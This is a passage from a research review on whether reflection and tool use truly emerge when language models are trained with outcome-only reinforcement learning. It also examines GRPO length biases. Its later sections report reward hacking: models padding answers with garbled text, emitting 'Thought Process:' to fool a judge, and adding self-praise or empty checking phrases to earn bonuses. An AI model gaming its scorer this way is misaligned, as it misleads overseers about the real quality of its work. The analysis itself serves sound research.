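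### Why changing course goes with wrong answers

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tests reflection by comparing responses that change course with those that do not, using more than a million responses. Instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models were trained with GRPO and tested at checkpoints during training on MATH-500, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. A response counted as changing course only if it contained an explicit cue, such as "wait", and GPT-4o judged that it had materially revised its approach.

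Shifts occurred in about 6.3% of responses and did not become more common with training. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, responses with a shift were right 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the rest. This comparison is misleading because about five-sixths of the shifts came from Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift. In mathematics alone, responses with a shift were right 14.4% of the time, compared with 32.7% for the rest. Hard questions may also cause both shifts and failures. Controlling for the question reduced the gap in mathematics from 18 percentage points to about 8.

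Even the remaining gap could exist if shifts do no harm. For example, a model might first get 60 of 100 attempts at a question right, then re-check 20 of the 40 wrong ones and repair 6. Responses with a re-check would then be right 30% of the time and the others 75% of the time, even though re-checking raised accuracy from 60% to 66% without making any right answer wrong. Re-checking can look harmful in this comparison because the model re-checks only attempts that started wrong.

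The training runs were also a weak test of whether useful reflection emerges. Mathematics responses were limited to 750 tokens, the prompt already told the model to try again if it found an error, and training raised mathematics accuracy by only 4 to 8 points. The researchers report similar results for DeepSeek-R1, but they give its rate of shifts as at most 0.25% in one place and 4.96% in another.

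A second experiment avoids the selection problem by making the model reconsider every answer. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro added the sentence "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." and sampled a second response. Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. In 320,000 pairs of responses, 50,574 answers went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. The second response therefore corrected 23% of the wrong answers and turned 23% of the right ones wrong. Accuracy improved only because about two-thirds of the first answers were wrong. If the rates stayed the same, a model whose first answers were about 51% accurate would not benefit.

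The crossword results are more extreme. When the model reconsidered its answers, it corrected 7% of the wrong ones and got 62% of the right ones wrong. Accuracy still rose slightly, from 9.7% to 10.2%, because so few answers were right to begin with. A rise in accuracy after reflection therefore does not show that the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

### A more sensitive alarm, but a quicker one

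Kou and colleagues' planted-error test on Olmo 3 gives a better idea of whether a model re-checks at the right moments. After zero RL, the model wrote "wait" more often after errors and, to a lesser degree, after correct steps. The increase after errors could mean that the model had become better at detecting them, or that it had become more inclined to write "wait" after any step.

Signal detection theory separates these with two numbers. Sensitivity, d′, measures how far apart the responses to errors and to correct steps are. The criterion, c, measures how much it takes to set off the alarm, and a lower value means that it goes off more readily. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, where 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1:

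d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | Base model | After zero RL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Wait" after a planted error (hit rate) | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| "Wait" after correct steps (false-alarm rate) | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| Criterion c | 0.46 | 0.01 |

Training changed both numbers. If it had only lowered the criterion to 0.01, "wait" would have followed about 65% of errors and 35% of correct steps. It actually followed more of the errors and fewer of the correct steps, so the word became both more frequent and a better sign of an error. This contradicted the researchers' prediction that it would lose its connection with errors.

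If one step in ten contains an error, most uses of "wait" would still follow correct work. About 21% of the base model's uses would follow an error, rising to 24% after training.

Reinforcement learning did not have the same effect on Olmo 3 Think, which had first learned from reasoning traces. At 7 billion parameters, its sensitivity rose only from 0.82 to 1.02 and its criterion barely changed. At 32 billion, its sensitivity fell from 0.97 to 0.86. The larger change in the zero RL run is some of the best evidence that outcome reward can improve the timing of an inherited habit. But the test covers only planted arithmetic errors, and it measures whether the model flags an error, not whether it fixes it.

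### When the judge is wrong

Kou and colleagues measured how often a "wait" leads to a revision, using labels that relied on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a judge. The share fell from 51% to 42% over the zero RL run, even as "wait" became more frequent. This fall may reflect the judge's errors. In the audit of 60 sentences, the same judge's labels showed revisions falling from 26.0% to 12.9%, while the experts' labels showed them rising from 1.3% to 15.9%. The second judge, gpt-oss-20b, also showed a rise, from 1.5% to 12.9%.

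Both judges had looked acceptable sentence by sentence, scoring 0.64 and 0.71 for agreement with the experts on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when revisions are rare, false positives can far outnumber them. Wrongly flagging a quarter of ordinary sentences is enough to turn a true rate of 1.3% into about 26%. If the judge had made this mistake equally often in both models, it would still have recorded a rise in revision, provided it flagged real revisions more often than ordinary sentences. It recorded a fall, so its error rate must have been lower for the trained model. The experts' figure for the trained model is itself imprecise, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 36.0%.

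The same difficulty affected an attempt to measure whether "wait" causes damage. Kou and colleagues inserted either "Wait," or the neutral "Next," after correct steps and let the model continue. The first judge saw revisions in 20.8% of the trained model's continuations after "Wait," and 5.5% after "Next," a difference of about 15 points. The second judge found a difference of only about 6 points. A rule that looked for changed values found no difference, but another model confirmed only 5 of the 50 flagged changes it checked. In a separate sample labelled by experts, the first judge had caught just 27% of the real revisions. Kou and colleagues therefore treat the experiment as inconclusive.

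### Revision without words

All of these methods search the text for revision, but a model can also change its answer before it writes anything. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that reasons by passing its internal state repeatedly through the same block of layers. Its developers trained it with varying numbers of passes, so its final layers can turn the state after any pass into an answer. Researchers can therefore track the model's leading answer from one pass to the next.

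They gave it 260 multiple-choice questions with four options each, shuffled the options 25 times per question, and let it run for 30 passes each time. They counted a case as backtracking if one option led for at least three passes in a row and the model later settled on another. The model backtracked in 32% of cases. For example, when asked how to classify starfish, it first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm". In 72% of the reversals, the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question.

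Cui and Ye tested only one model, Huginn, and its accuracy was 34% higher in cases with backtracking than in the others. In d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's mathematics experiments, written changes of course went with lower accuracy. The two results are not directly comparable, because Huginn is a small model with a looping design that most language models do not share, and it chose from four options that included the right answer. When Huginn reversed its answer, the new answer was right 52% of the time. Cui and Ye's breakdown of abandoned answers lists only wrong options, so it does not show how often Huginn replaced a right answer with a wrong one. They also did not investigate which part of Huginn's training produced the backtracking.

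## Does tool use arise when only the answer is rewarded?

Unlike a written re-check, a tool can give a model new information. A Python interpreter returns the true value of 17 × 24, even if the model expected a different one. If tool calls make correct answers more common, outcome reward should reinforce them, even though it doesn't reward them directly. Several teams tested this in 2025 by giving language models an interpreter or a search engine and rewarding them for correct answers.

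### What happens in a tool call

Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *ToRL*, trained base models to solve competition mathematics with Python. Each response was produced in a loop:

1. The model reasons in words and writes a block of code.
2. It writes the marker that opens an output block, and the system pauses it there.
3. The system runs the latest code in an isolated environment and inserts the result or, if the code failed, the last line of the error message.
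4. The model continues from the extended text. It may write more code or give its final answer.
5. A program compares the final answer with the key. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1.

The training update applies to the tokens the model wrote, including its code, but not to the tool results inserted among them. When the answer is correct, the update therefore reinforces the tool call, whether or not its result helped produce the answer.

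The second step can turn an existing writing habit into a tool call. Programming tutorials often show code followed by its output, and a model that has learned this pattern will invent the output if there is no interpreter. Here the system supplies the real output before the model can invent it. Some of the first tool calls may therefore need no new behaviour from the model.

Before the first reward, the experimenters have already provided the tool and the rule for calling it, much as the designers of the hide-and-seek experiment made "grab" and "lock" single actions. The base model also knows Python from pretraining, and ToRL's prompt includes the instruction to "integrate natural language reasoning with programs". Li and colleagues write that the model's tool-using abilities emerge "without explicit instruction". That may be true of when the model calls the interpreter or how it handles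 errors, but it is not true of writing programs, which the prompt tells it to do.

### Base models with a Python interpreter

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math base models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on 28,740 problems using GRPO. They gave the models no demonstrations of tool use and, in the main runs, no reward for calling the tool. Over the first 100 steps, the share of responses containing code rose from 40% to 80%. The share of programs that ran without errors also rose, and the models wrote less code after giving their answer.

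A starting rate of 40% means that reward amplified a habit that was already common. The prompt probably accounts for part of that rate. The choice of model may account for more, since Qwen2.5-Math models tend to reason in code even without an interpreter. Random rewards can strengthen that tendency too.

The improvement in the code is better evidence that the model learned from the answer reward. Correct responses contained working code more often than wrong ones, so rewarding correct answers also favoured working code. When Li and colleagues added a penalty of 0.5 for code that failed to run, accuracy did not improve. They suspect the penalty encouraged programs too simple to solve the problem.

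The interpreter also appears to have improved the model's answers. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, 14 percentage points more than a run without the tool, though that is a difference of only about four questions on a 30-question exam. The paper gives the model's average over five benchmarks as 62.1%, but the five scores it lists average 56.1%.

A second project, ZeroTIR, used Qwen's general base models instead of the mathematics versions. *Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025), which describes the project, reports that code use dipped early in training and then rose well above its starting level. The paper shows the starting level only as a point on a curve. It attributes the dip to the models' initial trouble writing good code. If so, code was at first more common among failures than among successes, and outcome reward would have discouraged it until the code improved.

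The rise did not happen in every run. The runs below used the same training problems and the same algorithm, PPO, an older relative of GRPO. The paper's "code ratio" can't simply be a count of executed calls, because it sometimes exceeds the number of calls allowed. It still separates the runs that used code from those that hardly did.

| Qwen2.5 base model | Calls allowed in training | Calls allowed in testing | Code ratio | Average accuracy, seven benchmarks |
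| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 2 | 2 | 0.07 | 10.3% |
| 1.5 billion | 4 | 4 | 2.16 | 16.3% |
| 1.5 billion | 20 | 20 | 4.09 | 17.2% |
| 7 billion | 0 | 4 | 0.14 | 22.7% |
| 7 billion | 20 | 20 | 3.49 | 31.0% |

With a limit of two calls, the smallest model hardly used the interpreter and did no better than without it. With a limit of four, it used code often and its accuracy rose by about six points. The table lists one run per setting, so the difference could be luck, but the two-call run shows that providing an interpreter and an outcome reward does not guarantee tool use.

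The 7-billion-parameter model trained without the interpreter hardly used it when it became available in testing. Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics was therefore not enough to teach the model to use the tool; it needed access during training. Nearly two-thirds of the accuracy gap between the two 7-billion-parameter runs comes from AIME 2024, where accuracy was 50.0% with the tool and 13.3% without it. The two runs tied on AIME 2025 and were within half a percentage point of each other on MATH-500.

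More than 90% of the correct responses with code ran only one program, even when the limit allowed more. The paper suggests that early attempts at several calls received little reward because the code was poor, and that training therefore favoured a single reliable call.

### Code repair after a supervised start

In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) taught a model to use tools by demonstration before applying reinforcement learning. They collected long written solutions to mathematics problems and had a language model replace manual calculations with code and its output. They kept the solutions that still reached the right answer and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. The reward in the reinforcement learning stage was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

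| Training of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 26.7% |
| Demonstrations with code only | 40.9% |
| Text demonstrations, then reinforcement learning without the tool | 40.0% |
| Demonstrations with code, then reinforcement learning with the tool | 67.0% |

Reinforcement learning raised the model's score 26 points above what it had reached by training on the demonstrations, so the model did much more than imitate them. By the end, nearly 98% of its responses contained code. Its programs were almost five times as long as before reinforcement learning, and it wrote them earlier in the response.

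Feng and colleagues also report an "aha moment" in which the model repairs its own code. It calls a function named "greedy" without defining it, gets an error, writes "Oops, the functions need to be defined in the same scope", and produces a version that runs. They call this ability emergent because the demonstrations included no explicit training in code repair.

The model could have learned to fix failed code before reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had already been through pretraining and instruction tuning, and programming forums are full of error messages followed by fixes. The long solutions used for the demonstrations may also have taught it to notice a mistake and go back. We cannot tell from one example whether the behaviour came from these sources or from the reward. A better test would give the same failed programs to the model before and after reinforcement learning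 and compare how often it fixes them.

ToRL reports a similar example and used no demonstrations, which rules out one possible source. But its main runs allowed only one tool call per response, so a model could write a corrected program but not run it. The example presumably comes from a run with a higher limit.

### Search engines

The same loop works with a search engine. The model writes a query between special tags, and the system inserts the documents it finds. *Search-R1* (2025) used this method with an outcome reward and allowed several searches per question. On average, two models scored 41% and 20% higher than baselines that also used retrieved documents. These gains are relative, so a 41% gain would raise a baseline score of 30% to about 42%. *ReSearch* (2025) trained a similar agent with GRPO, without examples of reasoning steps to imitate.

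These results show that a model can learn without demonstrations to search in ways that improve its answers. They are weaker evidence of where the habit of searching came from, because a gain in accuracy doesn't measure how often the model searched before training when given the same tags and instructions.

Some training methods described as outcome-based also teach search more directly. *R1-Searcher* (2025) trains the model in two stages. The first teaches it to use the retrieval system, and only the second trains it to answer questions correctly. One of the prompts also tells the model that it can search when its knowledge is uncertain, and gives the format for doing so.

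*An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) found that when models were trained to search, learning was more stable with strong search engines. This makes sense if only answers are rewarded, because a search that returns irrelevant documents does not make a correct answer more likely.

### When the answer reward was not enough

Outcome reward has been less successful at teaching models to use tools for examining images. Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads images as well as text, tools to zoom in, rotate or flip an image, and draw lines or points on it. When they rewarded correct answers and the required format, the model stayed near one tool call per question. They say the model almost never used tools, which seems too strong,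 but it didn't learn to chain several operations together.

The alternative began with a stage that rewarded the tool calls themselves. A zoom, for example, earned more reward if it covered the relevant object, and a rotation earned reward if it turned the page upright. A second stage went back to rewarding only answers and format, yet the model made about three to five tool calls per question throughout.

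The first stage helped most where the tools were clearly useful. On a set of documents, many of them rotated or flipped, the score rose from 50.2% before training to 62.6% with the answer reward alone and 77.3% with both stages. On questions about tables, the answer reward alone did about as well as both stages (70.6% against 70.2%). The two-stage model also trained for 200 more steps, which may explain some of its advantage.

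The first stage shows why rare tool calls are hard to reinforce. When Dong and colleagues gave credit only for marks within 10 pixels of the target, the model used the point-marking tool 0.23 times per question. When they gave partial credit for near misses, it used the tool 0.64 times. With the stricter reward, the model rarely succeeded by chance, so training had few successes to reinforce.

Reinforcement learning can remove tool use that a model learned from demonstrations. In *ToolVision*, Mao, Sun and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on demonstrations that included tool use. When they then ran reinforcement learning without a reward for using tools, the number of calls fell to zero while the total reward kept rising. They point out that every call is risky because the code may fail or the tool may return something misleading. If the model can often answer without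 the tool, avoiding it is safer.

Outcome reward increased code use in ToRL and eliminated tool use here. The two results are consistent if running code helps more with hard calculations than cropping helps with images the model can already read fairly well. The reward reinforces whatever raises accuracy for a particular model on particular questions, which sometimes means not using the tool.

Mao and colleagues also tried rewarding tool use directly, by adding 0.2 to the reward for every correct response that used a tool without errors. The model learned to perform pointless operations, such as displaying the same image again. On the Chinese version of a benchmark of real-world scenes, it scored 50.6%, down from 54.4% before reinforcement learning.

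The experimenters got better results by first measuring which questions needed tools. They sampled 16 answers to each question without tools and kept the questions that the model got right at most half the time. They then sampled eight more answers to each with tools available, and gave the largest bonus on questions where at least two correct answers used a tool and at most one did not. This version scored 68.7% on the same benchmark. It succeeded because the experimenters had built what they learned about where tools helped into the reward, so it does not show tool use arising from outcome reward alone.

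### Demonstrations against reinforcement in chemistry

*One Policy Is Enough* (Dariani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared supervised and reinforcement learning on chemistry questions that need about three tool calls each. A typical question asks for a compound's database number and a property that the model has to look up with that number. The table shows the share of 200 test questions whose final answers a judge model accepted.

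| Starting model | No training | Demonstrations only | Reinforcement only | Demonstrations, then reinforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.0% | 65.5% | 60.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.5% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.0% | 65.5% | 57.0% | 68.0% |

Demonstrations alone beat reinforcement learning alone for all three models. For Llama, adding reinforcement learning after the demonstrations even lowered the score.

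But the reward in this study was based on how the model's calls compared with a reference list of tools and arguments, not on the final answer. The demonstrations showed the model how to write a complete answer and the reward did not encourage this, so the table's comparison is partly unfair to reinforcement learning. The two methods were much closer when Llama was scored on choosing the right tools. Its F1 score, which penalises both missing and unnecessary calls, rose from 51.3 to 94.8 with demonstrations and to 94.5 with reinforcement learning.

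The experiment therefore cannot show what the model would have learned from an answer reward, but it shows that a short round of demonstrations can work at least as well as reinforcement learning, even when the reward is based on the tool calls themselves.

Dariani and colleagues also saw a model correct a misnamed argument after an error message. They argue that the demonstrations, which contained only successful calls, cannot have taught this. That rules out direct imitation of those examples, but as with ReTool, the instruction-tuned model may already have been able to make such repairs.

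### Separating the tool from the training

A model's score with a tool can improve because the model gets better at the questions, even if it learns nothing about the tool. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, separated this effect from learning to use the tool, which in their study crops and enlarges part of an image. They used two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no specific training with the tool, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which did. They then trained both with GRPO on about 15,000 questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

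The researchers tested each checkpoint twice, with and without the tool. This gives a simple identity:

change in accuracy with the tool = change in accuracy without it + change in the gap between the two

Most of the change occurred without the tool. Unaided accuracy rose from 48.4% to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 53.0% to 68.1% for Qwen3-VL. Ma and colleagues also added up the size of each component across training checkpoints, and the gap accounted for 30% of the total movement in Qwen2.5-VL and 22% in Qwen3-VL.

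These percentages measure movement in either direction, so they are not the tool's share of the improvement. In Qwen3-VL, the gap shrank during training because the model's unaided answers improved faster than its answers with the tool.

The gap between accuracy with and without the tool combines benefits and harms. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right without the tool. With the tool available, it crops the image on some questions, which fixes 8 wrong answers and spoils 3 right ones. On the questions where it doesn't crop, the tool's description in the prompt still changes some answers, fixing 2 and spoiling 2. The net gap is 8 + 2 − 3 − 2 = 5 points. If training reduced the spoiled answers from five to one, the gap would grow to 9 points, even though the tool fixed no more wrong answers than before.

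Training mostly reduced the harm from tool use. The tool's description interfered less with Qwen2.5-VL's answers, and Qwen3-VL made fewer harmful calls. The number of wrong answers that cropping corrected rose early and then levelled off for Qwen2.5-VL, and it fell for Qwen3-VL. This was partly because the models failed fewer questions without the tool, which left fewer to correct. But Ma and colleagues found that cropping did not become much better at correcting answers to questions that the model failed without the tool both before and after training.

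They also trained versions with no tool, and versions with a bonus of 0.1 for responses that were correct and used the tool. Comparing the versions answers different questions:

| Comparison | What it isolates | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained without or with the tool, both tested without it | Whether practice with the tool improves unaided answers | 64.4% without, 63.6% with | 67.8% without, 68.1% with |
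| Trained without or with the tool, both tested with it | Whether calling depends on practice during training | Calls nearly vanished without practice; useful calls continued with it | Similar in both versions |
| Answer reward with or without the bonus | What paying for calls adds | Many more calls, with more answers fixed and more spoiled | Little difference |

Practice with the tool contributed almost nothing to the unaided gains, since training without it produced nearly the same scores. Practice affected tool calling only in the model that was new to the tool. Qwen3-VL had apparently learned to call the tool so well in earlier training that the later recipe made little difference.

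GRPO can magnify even a bonus of 0.1. Suppose all eight responses to a question are correct and four of them used the tool. With the answer reward alone, they all score 1 and the model learns nothing from the group. With the bonus, four score 1.1 and four score 1.0. The mean is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1, as large as if half the answers had been wrong. The bonus therefore encourages tool use most strongly on questions that the model can already answer without the tool, which may be why Qwen2.5-VL made more helpful calls and more harmful ones.

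### How often, how well and when to call

Reward most clearly affected how often models called a tool. It doubled the share of responses containing code in ToRL and reduced tool calls to zero in Mao and colleagues' experiment. In both cases the model could use the tool before reinforcement learning began, so reward was adjusting an existing behaviour. ZeroTIR may have started from a lower rate of tool use, but its base models could also write Python, and the system ran whatever code they wrote.

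Outcome reward also improved models' tool use to some extent. ToRL's programs failed less often, although nothing penalised failure directly, and the vision models made fewer answers worse by using tools. The evidence that outcome reward taught models to solve problems they previously couldn't is stronger for code than for images. The best example is ReTool's 26-point gain over training on demonstrations alone, though some of that gain may come from better reasoning between tool calls.

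The evidence is weakest on whether models learned when a tool is needed. ReTool's model wrote code in 98% of its responses, so it hardly had to choose which questions called for it. Ma and colleagues examined 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL still got wrong after training, with or without the tool. The model had not used the tool in 271 of these cases. The researchers checked 100 of those and judged that it should have used the tool in 82. In the other 99 of the 370 cases, the model did crop the image, but 52 of the crops showed the wrong place. In 37 more, the crop showed what was needed and the model still gave the wrong answer.

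## Can the reward or the training algorithm imitate emergence?

Mao and colleagues gave their model a bonus for using tools, which led it to make pointless calls. A training algorithm can also distort a model's habits, even when the reward depends only on the right answer. This is harder to spot than a flaw in the reward because the cause is in the update formula.

Response length is especially prone to this problem. R1-Zero's responses grew throughout training, and many researchers took the growth as a sign that the model was learning to reflect. Liu and colleagues doubted this in their first post on the aha moment and attributed the growth to optimising rule-based rewards. Their follow-up traced part of the growth to two divisions in GRPO.

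### How dividing by length favours long failures

In its original form, GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response before averaging over the group. If a response has advantage A and L tokens, each token gets a weight of A/L. In a group where half the responses are correct, the advantages are +1 and −1, so the weights are:

| Response | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | +0.01 per token | +0.001 per token |
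| Wrong | −0.01 per token | −0.001 per token |

This has the same effect as dividing each response's advantage by its length. Each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 100 tokens. Liu and colleagues point out that training therefore favours longer responses among the wrong ones and shorter responses among the correct ones, whether the extra tokens contain a check, a digression or repetition.

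The two pulls cancel on average if right and wrong answers have the same mix of lengths, because the advantages in a group sum to zero. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues similarly that the bias matters little in GRPO, and more in GSPO, a variant that works with the probability of a whole response. But the pulls probably stop cancelling when a response goes wrong early. Nearly every continuation then fails, so only the pull towards length is left, and the model can learn to ramble when it is stuck.

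*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with the per-response average, its wrong answers were much longer than its right ones. This fits, but it is weak evidence by itself, since hard questions produce both longer answers and more mistakes.

### How dividing by the standard deviation reweights questions

GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of 16 responses, the standard deviation is 0.5 when 8 are correct and about 0.24 when only one is correct or only one is wrong. The division therefore multiplies advantages by 2 in the first case and by about 4 in the second. Relative to a half-solved question, a question with a single success or a single failure counts about twice as much as it would without the division.

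This difficulty bias changes which responses shape the model's habits, though it doesn't favour long or short responses as such. If the one success on a hard question came from a long derivation or a lucky guess, training strongly reinforces whatever else was in that response.

### Taking both divisions out

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO (GRPO Done Right). Dr. GRPO divides the loss by a constant, such as the maximum response length, instead of each response's length. Liu and colleagues compared it with ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using R1-Zero's prompt, questions from MATH, and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

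Responses grew under both algorithms while the reward was rising. When the reward slowed, they kept growing under GRPO, but Dr. GRPO limited their growth. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter, and accuracy was about the same. So the late growth under GRPO came largely from the algorithm, while the early growth happened even without either bias. Because the experiment removed both divisions at once, it doesn't show how much each contributed. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that removing them also makes the updates noisier.

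Liu and colleagues read the code of five popular open-source PPO implementations, including those behind the early replications SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. All five divided by response length, although PPO's formula does not. The growth in response length that other teams had seen under PPO may therefore not independently confirm that longer reasoning emerges. Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every block of text has the same length.

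### Why Ring-Zero found the opposite

Tang and colleagues ran the comparison on their 104-billion-parameter base model and got a result that seems to contradict this. Responses grew longer when they summed the loss over all tokens without dividing by length, but stayed about the same length when they averaged it within each response, as the original GRPO does. They chose the sum for the first stage of Ring-Zero because they wanted longer responses, and later went back to the average to stop the growth.

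Their sum treats length the same way as Dr. GRPO. This rule limited length growth in one experiment and caused it in the other.

The lengths of right and wrong answers may explain the difference. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that counting every token equally gives more total weight to the right or wrong answers, whichever are longer. Suppose a group has 8 right answers averaging 500 tokens and 8 wrong ones averaging 1,000. The per-response average gives both sides equal weight, while the token-level rule gives the wrong answers twice as much weight as the right ones. If the right answers are longer, they dominate the update instead.

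Huang and colleagues found that wrong answers were systematically longer in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In Ring-Zero, the longer answers may instead have been the better ones, because its base model rarely wrote out its steps at first. If so, the token-level sum lengthened responses because longer answers were better, and the per-response average suppressed useful growth in length. Comparing the lengths of right and wrong answers early in Ring-Zero's training would test this.

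The two teams also use "bias" differently. Liu and colleagues call their rule unbiased because its update, averaged over many samples, points towards higher expected reward. Huang and colleagues call token-level rules biased because the longer side dominates the update for a particular group. A rule can be unbiased in the first sense and still produce lopsided updates from 16 samples at a time.

The choice of algorithm also mattered. Tang and colleagues compared four algorithms with the same base model, data and learning rate. Responses lengthened faster under DAPO and CISPO, which boost improbable tokens more strongly, than under GRPO, and they hardly lengthened under GSPO. The growth rate of "thinking time" therefore depends partly on the algorithm, independently of what earns the reward.

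### Longer answers to solved questions

Not all of the growth in Ring-Zero's response length was useful. Tang and colleagues found that the model's answers kept getting longer even on easy questions it already answered correctly. Training with a response limit of 32,000 tokens instead of 16,000 nearly doubled the average length but barely raised the reward.

They call this "length inertia" and suggest that the model found a lazy way to accumulate reward by writing more. That explanation doesn't fit their reward, which gives at most two points per response regardless of length. GRPO also gets no signal from questions that the model always answers correctly in the right format. More likely, training on harder questions also lengthened the responses to solved ones, because the same weights produce both.

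This fits poorly with the reading of length as effort matched to difficulty. It doesn't rule out reflection, because the longer answers may have contained more re-checks, made where they could no longer help. We can't tell from the token count whether they did.

### Format rewards that leave room for padding

The format reward produced a clearer case of responses growing longer without more reasoning. Tang and colleagues first tried a loose rule that only required the model to put its reasoning between tags. Responses grew rapidly, but the reward did not rise. When the researchers read the responses, they found that the model gave its answer and then continued with endless garbled text, which the rule allowed.

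A stricter rule required separate tags around the answer and an end-of-text marker immediately after them. This fixed the problem, and the team used the rule throughout Ring-Zero's training. Judged by length alone, the run with the loose rule would have looked like a model learning to think for longer.

Rewards for consistent language, like the one in Kuaishou's SRPO run, can also mislead by inflating counts of self-correction. If a model sometimes re-checks its work in Chinese while answering in English, the reward could move those re-checks into English. A search for "wait" or "double check" would then find more of them, although the model checked no more often than before.

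### Scorers that reward the look of checking

An AI judge or a learned reward model may be swayed by the prose around a final answer, which a rule that compares only final answers ignores. Suppose a model cannot solve a question and gives 16 wrong answers, of which 8 include the words "let me verify this" with no real check. A rule scores all 16 zero, so the model learns nothing from them. If a judge instead accepts 3 of the 8 with the phrase and 1 of the 8 without it, the phrase appears in 3/4 of the accepted answers and 5/12 of the rejected ones. GRPO then makes the phrase more common, and the model learns to announce checks on questions it cannot solve.

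Judges do have biases of this kind. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) tested for length bias by having GPT-4-Turbo lengthen the worse of two answers and asking the judges to compare the pair again. In a test of the same bias in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), a judge that did not reason first gave consistent verdicts only about 74% of the time, and letting it reason made it more robust.

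Reasoning judges can still be swayed by the language of reflection. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) found that inserting "wait, let me think about it" between two candidate answers made judges such as DeepSeek-R1 more likely to choose the second. The experiment doesn't show that a response scores higher by containing such language, because the phrase stood between the answers rather than inside one, and these judges already tended to prefer later options.

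Evidence from training is more direct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty scoring. The most extreme case comes from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, in which Zhao and colleagues trained a model against a judge that tended to accept generic openings to a line of reasoning. In the end, 94% of the model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:", with no reasoning after them.

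Reward models that score individual steps have a subtler version of the problem. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested two of them. Both reliably gave similar scores when the wording of a solution changed but its meaning didn't, but they were inconsistent at detecting faulty logic. One failed to detect when a solution belonged to a different question, and the other failed to detect invented reasoning. Gupta and Joshi report that when a model was trained against such a scorer with GRPO, rephrasing its responses removed 43% of the gain in reward. A scorer that is insensitive to style on a fixed test set can still reinforce style during training, because the model keeps producing text that the test set didn't contain.

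In these cases it is hard to know how much of a rising score reflects real improvement. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this by adding a known bias to the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on scores from a judge, added 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as particular words or praise of the response's own quality, and tracked the quality score separately from the bonus. In six of eight settings the model learned to exploit the bonus, and its total score rose while the quality score stalled or fell.

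| Qwen3-4B | Instruction following | HealthBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Trained without a bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

The timing looked a lot like emergence. In the instruction-following runs, the model began exploiting the bonus for words at about step 116 and the one for self-praise at about step 478. In all but one of the affected runs, the rewarded feature then became at least 40% more common within 100 steps. Features that accompanied good answers at the start spread sooner, but self-praise also spread eventually, even though it had accompanied worse answers.

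None of the planted features was a re-check, so this is only an analogy for the spread of checking language. But it shows that the scorer's preferences alone can produce a sharp, late rise in a habit.

Researchers can look for such effects without deliberately introducing them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rescored responses with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and counted a criterion as met only if all three agreed. Gupta and Joshi report that with a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65% during training. The share showed no such trend with a strong judge.

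### Which zero RL runs does this affect?

Neither R1-Zero's reasoning training nor the SimpleRL-Zoo runs used a learned scorer, so a judge's tastes cannot explain the habits that grew there.

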